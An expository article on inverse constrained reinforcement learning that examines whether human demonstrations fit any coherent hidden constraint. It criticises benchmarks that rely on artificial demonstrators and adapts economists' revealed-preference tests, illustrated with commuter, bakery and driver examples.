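# Testing whether human demonstrations fit any coherent set of constraints

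## Human demonstrations, hidden constraints and what benchmarks leave untested

Constraint inference is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of people's behaviour to estimate the limits they respect. Driving is the usual example. A driver on a motorway wants to arrive soon but stays some distance behind the car ahead, and leaves more room in bad weather or behind a truck. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case. To drive as people do, an automated car has to learn the unwritten following distance and the unwritten top speed from their driving. The same problem arises for robots that work near people and for drug dosing, where doctors know the safe limits partly from experience.

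A demonstration is a recorded piece of behaviour, such as one drive or one treatment decision. The demonstrator, whom most papers call the "expert", is the person or program whose behaviour it records. The methods assume that each demonstrator pursues a stable goal within stable limits, which may be false of people. A driver who stays fifteen metres behind the car ahead on Monday and forty on Tuesday, on the same road in the same traffic and weather, may have no fixed following distance for the methods to infer.

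### The constrained decision process

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the training of a program by trial and reward. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as where the car is, how fast it is moving and where nearby vehicles are. An action $a$ is what the driver does next, such as braking or changing lane. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward $r(s,a)$, which economists call utility, is a number for each step that represents the demonstrator's goal. For a driver in a hurry, it might be minus one for every second on the road.

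A constraint is a limit on which behaviours are allowed, whatever reward they would bring. The standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, expresses it with a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step and a threshold $\varepsilon$ for the total. The best policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon ,$$

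where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what may happen and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. For the driver, the cost could be 1 at every moment when the gap is under 20 metres and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the constraint is hard, and the gap must never fall below 20 metres. A positive $\varepsilon$ gives a soft constraint, which tolerates an occasional lapse as long as the average stays low.

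A strong enough dislike can produce the same behaviour as a constraint until circumstances change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two routes. The shorter earns a reward of 10 and the longer 9, yet the demonstrator always takes the longer. Either something forbids the shorter route, or the demonstrator dislikes it by more than 1, say by 2. If the longer route's reward then falls to 7, a demonstrator with the dislike switches to the shorter route, which is still worth 8 to them (10 minus 2), while a demonstrator under the constraint keeps taking the longer one. The original drives fit both explanations, so most constraint inference takes the reward as known and attributes to the constraint any behaviour the reward does not explain.

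### From demonstrations to a constraint

Constraint inference runs the decision problem backwards, which is why its other name is inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The survey illustrates the procedure with a program that must cross a grid:

1. Assume a reward, here one that favours short paths.
2. Compute the best behaviour with no constraint, which is the direct path to the goal.
3. Compare it with the demonstrations. Where the computed path crosses squares that the demonstrator never entered, forbid those squares.
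4. Compute the best behaviour again under the new constraint, and repeat until it matches what the demonstrator did.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) illustrate the idea with a cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Two bridges lead to a goal. The lower one is quicker, but a demonstrator takes the upper one because a lion sits on the lower. The program's training simulator contains no lion, but the program can still infer from the detour alone that there is some reason to avoid the lower bridge.

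Demonstrators also make mistakes, so the methods need a model of error. The usual one is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann or maximum-entropy choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Here the options are whole trajectories, and a trajectory has probability proportional to $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ if the constraint allows it and zero if it does not. The number $\beta$ measures how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect optimization. Whether human error has this shape is a separate empirical matter. For $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ and a candidate set $C$ of forbidden steps, the likelihood is

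$$p(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i)}{Z_C}, \qquad Z_C = \sum_{\tau \text{ allowed by } C} e^{\beta r(\tau)} .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i)$ equals 1 if $C$ allows the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The method picks the $C$ that makes this number largest.

The demonstrations and the reward are both given, so the numerator does not change with $C$ as long as $C$ allows everything the demonstrator did. Only $Z_C$ can change, and it shrinks when $C$ forbids trajectories that nobody demonstrated, especially those with the highest reward. In the two-route example with $\beta = 1$, the model without a constraint gives the longer route a probability of about 0.27, so the chance of ten such drives in a row is about two in a million. Forbidding the shorter route raises that chance to 1. This looks like overwhelming evidence for a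 constraint, but the result would be the same if the driver had an old map or liked to pass a friend's house.

Suppose instead that the driver took each route five times. Any constraint that forbids either route now contradicts the demonstrations, so the search returns the empty constraint as its best answer. The method cannot show that the model is wrong, because the empty constraint permits everything the demonstrator did and so always has a positive likelihood. Maximization ranks the constraints assuming that one of them is true, so it produces a ranking even for a demonstrator with no stable limit.

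The likelihood alone favours forbidding everything that nobody did. Researchers therefore add a penalty on the size of the constraint and look for the smallest one that explains the data. The penalty changes which constraint is selected, but the method still always selects one. This is also true when a neural network replaces the list of forbidden squares. Training then raises the network's safety score on steps that the demonstrator took and lowers it on steps that the current program takes. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the update as choosing the constraint that best separates the states the two of them visit. Since almost any two sets of states differ somewhere, the network will find a difference.

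In the limitations section of *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Gaurav and colleagues hypothesized that, given sub-optimal demonstrations, their method would learn alternative constraints under which those demonstrations become optimal, so it would encode the demonstrator's errors as constraints.

### How the 2022 benchmark makes its demonstrations

The field's first common test bed, published by Liu and colleagues in 2022, does not test for such errors because it contains no human demonstrators. Liu and colleagues explain that they could not use recordings of human drivers because scoring a method requires knowing whether the learned constraint is correct, and the exact constraints that human drivers satisfy are unknown.

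They make artificial demonstrators instead. First they choose a constraint and write it as a function that equals 1 on a violation and 0 otherwise. Then they train a program under that constraint with a standard algorithm that penalizes violations and adjusts the penalty until the program complies. Finally they run the trained program and keep only the runs without violations. Most of the environments are simulated robots with an invisible wall, such as a two-legged "half-cheetah" that may not go further back than −3 on the horizontal axis.

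The highway environment uses recorded human traffic, but its demonstrations come from a trained program. The traffic comes from HighD, a collection of vehicle trajectories recorded on German motorways, which the researchers cut into 3,041 scenarios. In each one, a program controls a randomly chosen car amid the recorded traffic. The demonstrations were produced under a limit that the researchers imposed, either a speed of at most 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars. Both the benchmark paper and the later survey nevertheless describe the task as learning the constraints of human drivers.

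They explain in an appendix how they chose these numbers. They tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, which are closer to the legal limits of most countries, but in many scenarios the recorded car was already going faster than that at the start, so every run counted as a violation. They also tried gaps of 40 and 60 metres. The usual advice to keep two seconds' distance gives 60 metres at the average speed in the data, but the trained program kept driving off the road to maintain that gap. The 20 metres they chose is two thirds of a second at the same speed. They thus selected thresholds that gave a useful contrast between programs trained with the limit and programs trained without it, and did not estimate them from the drivers' behaviour.

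Each method receives two scores. The violation rate is the probability that the learned policy breaks the imposed constraint during a run, and the feasible reward is what the policy collects before its first violation. Both are needed because a policy can keep its violations down by driving badly. The paper's own method broke the speed limit in 24 percent of test runs and the minimum gap in 31 percent. A rival method broke them in only 14 and 19 percent, but it collected far less reward and left the road much more often.

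This design is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since a known answer makes errors visible. On small grids, most of the methods learned policies that matched the demonstrator well, but the constraints they recovered differed significantly from the true ones and were usually too large. So even where a true constraint exists, good imitation is weak evidence that a method has found it.

Liu and colleagues also studied demonstrators who break the rules. They inserted random actions while generating the data, so that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the trajectories contained a violation. The learned policies broke the constraint more often as that share rose. This is the closest the benchmark comes to human inconsistency, but the demonstrator is still a program trained to respect one fixed constraint. A person's limits may drift or depend on how the options look.

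### What newer work does

Researchers still use artificial demonstrators in 2026. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, test their method on mazes and simulated robots, including the same half-cheetah with its wall at −3. They use the true constraint, which is hidden from the method, only for scoring. The method relies unusually directly on the demonstrator's optimality. It perturbs the demonstrated actions slightly, predicts the outcome, and labels the variants that would have earned more reward as forbidden. Zhang, Chou and Chiu justify this label with a lemma showing that if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, any alternative that earns more reward must break the constraint somewhere. They do not expect demonstrators to be exactly optimal in practice, and they treat the label as a soft guide.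 If a human driver simply overlooked a better line through traffic, the method would wrongly label that line as forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues gave their method the form of the constraint and left only the wall's position to find. The wall was at −3 in both tests, and the method estimated −2.98 for the half-cheetah but −2.05 for a four-legged robot. They link the larger error to the four-legged robot's demonstrations, which met the mathematical conditions for an optimum less closely. So even artificial demonstrators can be suboptimal enough to shift the estimate by almost a third.

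Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, used demonstrations from people. They collected 40 keyboard-controlled human runs for each of four tasks in a public simulator, and reported that no public set of human demonstrations existed for these tasks. But the constraint is still artificial. The simulator assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour, which is hidden from the learning programs and used to score them. The human runs had zero cost in all four tasks.

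So these people followed the simulator's rules, but it is less clear whether they did as well as possible within them. In a task of steering to a goal among obstacles, they averaged a reward of 11.4, against 27.5 for a program trained with no constraint, which had a cost of 49. Avoiding obstacles presumably explains part of that shortfall, but caution or clumsiness at the keyboard may also contribute, and a method that takes the reward as known will treat the whole shortfall as evidence of a constraint. The 2022 benchmark's own method, trained on these human runs, ended with a cost of 63, worse than with no constraint. Forty runs may be too few for the method, or the runs may not fit its underlying model, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

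A few researchers do learn constraints from recorded drivers. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) extracts rules, in the form of numerical bounds, from the human trajectories in HighD. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) use drone recordings of German traffic to fit a function that scores each small change of state, with low scores for changes that human drivers often make. They then plan routes on which the score never exceeds a cutoff, and report a violation rate of 0.0 percent for this learned constraint. Because the rate is the share of steps at which the score exceeds that same cutoff, it confirms only that the planner obeys the rule it was given. It could be the same even if the recorded drivers had followed no stable rule.

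In the simulated tests, the true constraint is known because the experimenters set it. With recorded drivers, there is no known constraint to compare against, so the score uses the learned one instead. Neither test can show that people lack the kind of constraint the method is designed to estimate. Testing for that requires checking, before estimating a constraint, whether any constraint fits the human data, given what the person was trying to achieve.

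## State a hypothesis that the data could contradict

Suppose a commuter takes the bridge to work on Monday, which takes 30 minutes, although the village road would take 25. She may never use the village road, avoid it only on Mondays, dislike it, or not have known it was open. "Some constraint explains this" is consistent with all of these explanations and with anything she might do on Tuesday. It becomes a testable hypothesis once we specify what is known about her, what is hidden, and what stays the same from one day to the next.

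In *Choice and Market Design*, Alva and Doğan (2021) say that a record of one choice needs three parts: the option chosen, the menu of options open to the person, and the conditions at the time. They call a theory falsifiable if some observable pattern of choices would be inconsistent with it. They call it testable if there is also a procedure that uses only the data to either reject the theory or find a goal that fits. Data are rationalizable if some goal and constraint of the kind the hypothesis allows make every observed choice a best one, so whether data are rationalizable depends on how many goals and constraints the hypothesis allows.

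### A constraint that may change with every choice

If the constraint may change freely, every possible record is rationalizable. Let $x_t$ be what the person chose from the menu $B_t$ on occasion $t$, and let $C_t$ be the set of options that the constraint allows on that occasion. The proof takes two lines:

1. For every $t$, let $C_t = \{x_t\}$, so that the chosen option is the only one allowed.
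2. Then $x_t$ is the only allowed option in $B_t$, and so it is the best one under any reward whatever.

The proof would still hold if the commuter picked her route by rolling a die, or if we assumed that she wants to arrive as late as possible. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out the same problem for models in which people overlook some of their options. One can always claim that a person picked something because they ignored everything else, and then we learn nothing about their preferences from the choice.

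If the reward can be anything, every record again fits, because we can assign a reward of 1 to the chosen option on each occasion and 0 to everything else. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer one shared constraint from drivers whose goals are unknown and may all differ. No set of drives could show that these drivers fail to pursue their goals, but the method's safety guarantee doesn't depend on whether they do. The guarantee assumes that every demonstration was safe and that the limits are the same for everyone. The method then allows only the demonstrated behaviours and mixtures of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the true limits could be exactly that tight.

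Letting a limit depend on context can cause a milder version of the problem. Liu and colleagues open their survey with a following distance that can shrink in slow, dense traffic and should grow in bad weather. This limit is sensible, and one can state it as a fixed rule, with one distance for dry roads and another for wet. But if the distance may depend on the weather, the traffic, the hour, the passengers and the driver's mood, hardly any two drives share the same conditions. Each drive then gets its own limit, and the two-line proof applies again. The rule has to use categories broad enough that several choices fall into each.

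### Four hypotheses about the commuter

The table takes the constraint to be hard, meaning a set of allowed routes with no tolerance for lapses.

| What is known and what is hidden | What stays fixed | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal known, constraint hidden | The constraint | She passes over a route that serves the goal better, though she used that route on another day |
| Limits known, goal hidden | The goal | Her choices among permitted routes run in a circle, and none of them is a tie |
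| Goal and constraint both hidden | Both | The same circle |
| Constraint hidden and free to vary | Nothing about the constraint | Nothing |

For the first row, suppose we know that she wants the shortest journey. Her choice of the bridge on Monday fits the hypothesis, since the village road may be off limits. On Wednesday the bridge takes 35 minutes and the village road 28, and she chooses the village road. It must therefore have been allowed on Monday too, when she should have taken it, so the two mornings together refute the hypothesis.

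They refute it only because the limit stayed the same. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention*, derive a test for known goals in which one hidden cost function is fixed but the threshold may differ from choice to choice. If the cost is danger, the commuter may have tolerated less of it on Monday than on Wednesday, and the contradiction disappears. It would return if the bridge had needed only 26 minutes on Wednesday. Rejecting the faster village road on Monday implies that it is more dangerous than the bridge, and rejecting the faster bridge on Wednesday would imply the reverse, so no single ranking of the roads by danger could explain both choices.

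In the second row, roadworks close one route each day and we don't know what she wants. She takes the motorway when the alternative is the bridge, the bridge when the alternative is the village road, and the village road when the alternative is the motorway. If no two routes are equally good to her, her preferences form a circle, which is impossible for any fixed goal. Economists test for such circles with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

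### A hidden but fixed constraint removes no circle

It is tempting to think that the third row is more forgiving than the second, because it has a hidden constraint to fall back on. With ties excluded, it isn't. Write $u$ for the hidden reward and $M$, $B$ and $V$ for the three routes. The commuter took each of them at some point, so a fixed constraint must allow all three. On each of the three mornings, then, the route she passed over was both open and allowed, and

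$$u(M) > u(B) > u(V) > u(M).$$

The same reasoning applies to circles of any length. The person chose each option in a circle over the next one, so every option in it must have been allowed. A hidden constraint can forbid only options the person never chose, and none of those are in the circle.

So this test can reject the hypothesis that a person pursues a stable goal within stable limits, but passing it is not evidence for the limits in particular. If the commuter never takes the village road, she may be forbidden to use it or may simply like it least, and her choices are consistent with either explanation.

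The argument works only for hard constraints. A soft constraint, which caps an average, may allow the village road once a fortnight, so one trip along it does not show that she was allowed to take it the next day. The comparison then has to cover her whole pattern of driving over the fortnight.

If the hypothesis allows ties, the commuter can keep choosing the three routes in a circle without contradicting herself, because she may like them all equally. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that a constant utility fits every possible set of purchases. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the machine learning counterpart, that a constant reward makes every policy optimal. Whether to allow ties is partly a decision about how to read the data. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert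 (2017), in *Preference Identification*, distinguish strong rationalization, in which the chosen option must rank strictly above the rejected one, from weak rationalization, in which it need only rank at least as high. The weak reading is more cautious, because an experimenter who asks for a single choice doesn't learn whether the person liked the other option just as much.

For purchases, economists usually allow ties but assume that near any basket there is another one the shopper would like better, such as one with slightly more in it. Suppose a shopper buys 4 apples and 1 loaf in a week when apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and 1 apple and 4 loaves in a week when the prices are reversed. Each week she spends 9, and the other week's basket would have cost 6. She could have bought that basket and something extra with the remaining 3, so she must strictly prefer the one she bought. Her purchases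 in the two weeks therefore imply opposite preferences between the same two baskets.

This inference fails if a hidden constraint allows her to buy only these two baskets. The extra purchase was then never possible, and she may be indifferent between them. Her choices can then be consistent, because the constraint forbids the unobserved basket that turned a possible tie into a strict preference. Anyone testing the third row therefore has to exclude ties some other way, such as adding a minute to whichever route the commuter picks and seeing whether she still picks it. If she does, and she dislikes delay, her preference was strict.

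### When a constraint looks like a penalty

In the survey's two-route example, a ban and a dislike worth 2 produced the same drives until the rewards changed. The general reason is a standard device of optimization, the Lagrangian. Instead of maximizing the reward $r$ subject to a limit on the cost $c$, one drops the limit and charges a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost:

$$\max_x \; r(x) - \lambda\, c(x).$$

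Let the village road have a cost of 1 and the other routes a cost of 0. If the village road is worth 2 more to the commuter than the next best route, any $\lambda$ above 2 keeps her off it, exactly as a ban would. Training algorithms use this equivalence. For example, *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) trains a program on $r - \lambda c$, raises $\lambda$ if the program's cost is over the limit, lowers it if the cost is under, and repeats.

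The equivalence between constraints and penalties can fail even within one task. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over penalties in deep learning, gives an example in which $x$ lies between 0 and $\pi/2$ and the aim is to make $\cos x$ small while keeping $\sin x$ within a limit below 1. The best allowed $x$ is where $\sin x$ equals the limit. If a fixed penalty per unit of $\sin x$ replaces the limit, a penalty below 1 makes the best $x$ equal to $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is over the limit, and a penalty above 1 makes it 0, where $\sin x$ is under the limit. No fixed penalty per unit puts the best $x$ at the limit. A penalty that applies only beyond the limit could, so observing one task can rule out some penalties but not all of them.

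Offering a larger bonus distinguishes a penalty from a true constraint more clearly. Suppose that the commuter's routes are otherwise equally good, that using the village road carries a penalty of 5, and that an experimenter offers her a bonus for using it. She would refuse a bonus of 3, which would leave her with $3 - 5 = -2$, but accept a bonus of 8, which would leave her with $8 - 5 = 3$. If she is under a true constraint, she would refuse both bonuses.

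If she accepts even once, the village road was not forbidden. If she refuses 8, her penalty is at least 8, but she might still accept 20. No finite series of refusals can therefore prove a constraint, though a penalty larger than any stake she will ever face has the same effect in practice.

The hypothesis also has to state that the limit is the same at both bonuses. A person may have a rule with an exception, such as never speeding except on the way to a hospital. If the constraint may depend on the stakes, then "forbidden unless the bonus exceeds 5" predicts the same behavior at every bonus as a penalty of 5, and the experiment can't tell the two apart.

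The penalty must also stay the same across tasks. Lindner and colleagues prove that one penalty shared by two tasks may be unable to reproduce the best constrained behaviour in both, even when the rewards are known. Suppose the commuter may take a risky shortcut on at most one trip in ten, and the shortcut is worth 3 to her in one season and 8 in another. She takes it as often as she is allowed in both seasons. If she faced a penalty instead of a limit, mixing the two routes would be optimal only if they were equally good, so the penalty would have to be 3 in the first season and 8 in the second. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the learned constraint differently for each task. That is a reasonable way to train a program, but it is unsuitable for testing a fixed penalty against a fixed constraint, because it lets the penalty vary.

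### What to write down before testing

The first thing to specify is whose behaviour the hypothesis covers. If one driver always prefers the bridge to the motorway and another always prefers the motorway, each is consistent, but their pooled trips will contain a contradiction. The hypothesis can still be that all drivers share a constraint, as Lindner and colleagues assume, but then each driver needs a separate goal, and a failure in the pooled data is not evidence that any individual driver is inconsistent.

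The hypothesis next specifies the tasks, and the reward in each if it takes the reward as known. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of recovering a constraint shared by many tasks, such as a car having to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Varied tasks help only if the constraint interferes with some of them. Kim and colleagues show that a constraint can be completely identified from optimal behaviour if there are as many distinct policies as state-action pairs, and each policy goes right up to the constraint's limit. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, that is 400 policies. Rejecting the hypothesis can take far less data, as in the commuter example, where two mornings were enough.

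Recordings of behaviour most often lack the menu, the set of options the person chose from. A drone video shows the lane a driver took and perhaps the lanes that were free, but not which of them the driver noticed. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) warns that the basic revealed-preference argument fails when the researcher does not observe this set, and that researchers usually assume, often without saying so, that it contained every feasible option. Masatlioglu and colleagues replace that assumption with a restriction on attention that data can refute. Their model is still broad. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show in *Limited attention and models of choice* that many other models of choice can be represented as special cases of it.

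The menus also have to overlap enough for choices to conflict. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) gives a two-good example in which about 82 percent of all possible choices are consistent with a stable preference, and the share rises when a third good is added. A falsifiable hypothesis can therefore be consistent with most of the choices a person might make.

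The last part of the entry lists what stays constant: the goal, the limit, its threshold, and what the person knows about the options. For the commuter, the whole entry might read: "One driver, on weekday mornings in May, chooses among the three routes on her navigation screen, with the travel times shown there. She wants the shortest time, and she does not use a fixed set of routes, which is the same in rain and in sunshine." The hypothesis is false if she passes over the village road on a dry Monday when it is the fastest route, then takes it on a wet Wednesday. Adding afterwards that she uses the village road only in the rain would make a new hypothesis, which would have to be tested on new mornings.

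## Test for a hidden constraint when the goal is known

Constraint inference assumes that the goal is known and the constraints are hidden. In the commuter example, two mornings were enough to refute such a hypothesis. Economists worked out the general test for firms. They know the prices at which a firm buys and sells, and they assume that it seeks profit, but they can't see which combinations of inputs and outputs its equipment and know-how allow.

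### Firms with known prices and a hidden technology

Let $y_t$ list what a firm produced and used up in period $t$, with outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones, and let $p_t$ list the prices. The profit is then $p_t \cdot y_t$. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to test such records without assuming any formula for the technology. His condition, the weak axiom of profit maximization, is

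$$p_t \cdot y_t \;\ge\; p_t \cdot y_s \qquad \text{for all } s \text{ and } t .$$

In words, nothing the firm did in another period would have earned more at this period's prices.

Suppose a bakery turns 8 units of flour into 10 loaves in May, when a loaf sells for 3 and a unit of flour costs 1. Its profit is 22. In June a loaf sells for 2, flour still costs 1, and the bakery turns 9 units of flour into 12 loaves, for a profit of 15. At May's prices, the June plan would have earned 27. If the bakery's technology was the same in both months, it did not maximize profit in May.

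The axiom is both necessary and sufficient for profit maximization with a fixed technology:

1. Suppose that one feasible set $Y$ applies in every period and the firm always picks the most profitable plan in it. The firm carried out $y_s$, so $y_s$ is in $Y$. It was therefore available in period $t$ too, and cannot have been more profitable than $y_t$.
2. Conversely, suppose that all the inequalities hold. Let $Y$ consist of the observed plans and nothing else. Then the inequalities state that $y_t$ is the most profitable plan in $Y$ at the prices $p_t$.

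Real technologies don't consist of a few isolated plans, so economists can add mixtures of the observed plans, and wasteful versions of them, to $Y$. Every observed choice remains optimal, because a mixture's profit is a weighted average of the observed plans' profits, which never exceeds the highest of them, and wasting bread or flour adds no profit. The idea predates Varian's name for it. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, credits Afriat and Samuelson with similar inequalities, and Aguiar, Allen and Kashaev (2018), in *Prices, Profits, Proxies, and Production*, point to necessary and sufficient conditions that Hanoch and Rothschild published in 1972.

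### From production plans to demonstrations

The two-step proof does not depend on profit being price times quantity. We can replace profit with any known reward $r_t$, and the technology with a hidden set $F$ of options that the constraint allows. If a person chose $x_t$ in task $t$, some fixed $F$ explains all the choices exactly when

$$r_t(x_t) \;\ge\; r_t(x_s) \qquad \text{whenever } x_s \text{ was on the menu in task } t .$$

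If $F$ is fixed, it must contain everything the person ever chose, so none of those options can be better than $x_t$ in task $t$ if they are on its menu. Conversely, if the inequalities hold, an $F$ that contains only the observed choices explains them all. The test compares $x_t$ only with options on the menu because other options may not accomplish the task. For example, a drive to the airport is not a way of getting to the office. Similarly, for firms that minimize the cost of a required output, Varian compares a plan only with plans that produced at least as much.

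For example, suppose a driver's trips differ in two features, time saved and comfort. On trip A she is late, so the known reward gives the features weights of 3 and 1. On trip B she has a carsick passenger, and the weights are 1 and 3. She can drive in either of two styles:

| Style (time saved, comfort) | Reward on trip A | Reward on trip B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 9 | 11 |
| (3, 2) | 11 | 9 |

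If she drives (2, 3) on trip A and (3, 2) on trip B, she fails the test. Her choice on trip B shows that (3, 2) was allowed, and on trip A it would have earned 11 instead of 9. If she swaps the two styles, she passes. The constraint must then forbid (3, 3), because it would have earned 12 on either trip, more than the style she chose. It may or may not forbid (2, 2), which would have earned only 8 on either trip.

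Because the reward is known, each comparison can be checked separately, and $T$ demonstrations need at most $T(T-1)$ comparisons. A single demonstration always passes. If the person repeats the same task with the same menu, every repetition must earn exactly the same reward to pass. The driver who alternated between a route worth 10 and a route worth 9 therefore fails, although the likelihood method returned an empty constraint for him. Almost any real driver would fail this exact test, so the size of the violations matters as well as their existence.

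A close relative of this result is the test by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy that lets the threshold differ from task to task. For rewards that increase in every feature, they prove that one hidden cost function explains the choices exactly when there are positive numbers $g_t$ and $\lambda_t$ such that

$$g_s - g_t \;\ge\; \lambda_t\,\big[\,r_t(x_s) - r_t(x_t)\,\big] \qquad \text{for all } s \text{ and } t .$$

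Here $g_t$ is the cost of the option chosen in task $t$. If $x_s$ would have earned more than $x_t$ in task $t$, the right-hand side is positive, so $x_s$ must cost more than $x_t$. The driver who failed also fails this more lenient test, because her choice on trip A implies that (3, 2) costs more than (2, 3), and her choice on trip B implies the opposite.

When every task has the same threshold, all the $g_t$ are equal, and the inequality reduces to the weak axiom with rewards in place of profits. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's formula then gives every observed choice the same cost, and gives a higher cost to any option that would have beaten an observed choice in its own task. The reconstructed cost therefore separates allowed options from forbidden ones, and it describes the most permissive constraint that fits the data. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy set this case aside as degenerate because,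 they write, the cost would be constant, but it is constant only across the observed choices.

### Reading a failure

A failed test refutes the hypothesis as a whole, which includes the reward the researcher took as known. For (2, 3) to be the better choice on trip A, comfort would have to count for at least as much as time. If the researcher only guessed at weights of 3 and 1, the failure is more likely to come from the guess than from the driver. A wrong reward is a less likely explanation if the driver was paid by the minute.

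The pattern of violations can also suggest their cause. Varian suggests that if a firm's missed opportunities are mostly plans it carried out later, as with the bakery, the firm was probably learning, and the better plans were not feasible earlier. If most violations involve a single firm, that firm may lack technology that the others have. The same reasoning applies to a learner driver, or to pooled recordings of several drivers in which one car has a weak engine.

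When drivers differ in skill, we need a weaker test. Aguiar and colleagues assume that a more productive firm can do everything a less productive one can, and more. If we can rank drivers this way, an expert must do at least as well on the expert's task as any novice's demonstration would have done there, but a novice need not match the expert. The proof is the same as before, except that each driver's allowed set contains only the choices of drivers who rank no higher.

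When some demonstrations fail, the others may still fit a common constraint. Maindiratta and Banker (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Technical and Allocative Efficiencies in Production*, look for the firms that could be maximizing profit under some feasible set that contains every observed plan. They prove that one such set works for all of these firms. The set still includes the plans of firms that fail this test, because a bad plan is still evidence of what was possible. In the bakery's case, June passes the test but May fails, and in the driver's case, both trips fail.

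Some methods for inferring constraints have this leniency built in, so they always find a constraint that fits. *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization* (Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2020) starts from human decisions for which the official limits are unreliable. Oncologists sometimes approve radiotherapy plans that break the clinical guidelines, and reject plans that satisfy them because they think a better one is achievable. The method takes one known objective and a set of accepted plans, and requires only that the best of these plans be optimal and the rest be allowed. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh prove that some constraint always meets this requirement, since it is enough to forbid everything better than the best observed plan. In their application to diets, if a dieter wants as little sodium as possible and her intake varies from day to day, the method treats her lowest-sodium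 day as optimal and the other days as allowed. If the same foods were available each day, the weak axiom would count all those other days as violations.

Explicit rejections make a contradiction possible again. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) uses both accepted and rejected observations and assumes that they do not contradict each other. They would if an expert rejected a weighted average of plans the expert had accepted, because any convex region that contains the accepted plans also contains their weighted averages. With human data, one should check this assumption before using the method.

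### Splicing demonstrations together

Many constraints forbid single steps, such as entering a particular square or driving above a certain speed. The test is stronger for these constraints, because every step that anyone demonstrated must be allowed, whatever came before or after it.

Suppose the commuter wants to reach the office in as few steps as possible. From home she reaches the market square in 3 steps and then takes 5 more to the office. On another day she sets out from her sister's house, passes the same square, and gets from there to the office in 3 steps. The first 3 steps of the drive from home and the last 3 of the other drive make a route of 6 steps from home to the office, but she took 8. Every step of the shorter route was allowed, so no set of forbidden steps explains her drive from home. Comparing only whole drives would miss this contradiction, because the two drives start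 in different places.

Some set of forbidden steps explains the demonstrations exactly when no route made of demonstrated steps is better than a demonstration for the same task. If such a route existed, every constraint consistent with the demonstrations would allow it, so the person should have taken it. If none exists, we can forbid every step that nobody demonstrated. Only routes made of demonstrated steps then remain, and none of them is better than the demonstration for its task. To run the test, one draws a map with only the demonstrated steps, computes the best route for each task, and compares it with the demonstration.

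*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* contains a version of this test written as an integer program. The program marks each cell of a grid as safe or unsafe. Every cell that a demonstration visited must be safe, and every route with a lower cost than the demonstration must pass through at least one unsafe cell. The program has no solution exactly when some lower-cost route runs entirely through visited cells. Because the program forbids cells rather than steps, it also allows moves between visited cells that nobody made, so more routes could refute the hypothesis.

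An experiment in the same paper shows how much can be learned from the better routes that a demonstrator did not take. A grid of 25 squares has more than 33 million possible sets of forbidden squares. One demonstration around a U-shaped obstacle left 11,648 of them, and three more reduced the number to 48, 12 and finally 3. If the researchers had used only the fact that the visited squares were safe, 256 sets would have remained after the four demonstrations. If the demonstrations had contradicted each other, no sets would have remained. No further task could have distinguished the last three sets, because passing up a better route proves only that at least one of its squares is forbidden, not which one.

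The paper also reports a test in which people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. Human steering is not exactly optimal, so the researchers treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90 percent of the demonstration's. The assumed probability that a route was unsafe fell steadily to zero as its cost rose from 90 to 100 percent. The commuter's drive fails even with this margin, since 90 percent of 8 steps is 7.2 and the spliced route takes only 6. But the 10 percent margin was an assumption about the drivers, and a researcher who chose it after seeing the data could make almost any drive pass.

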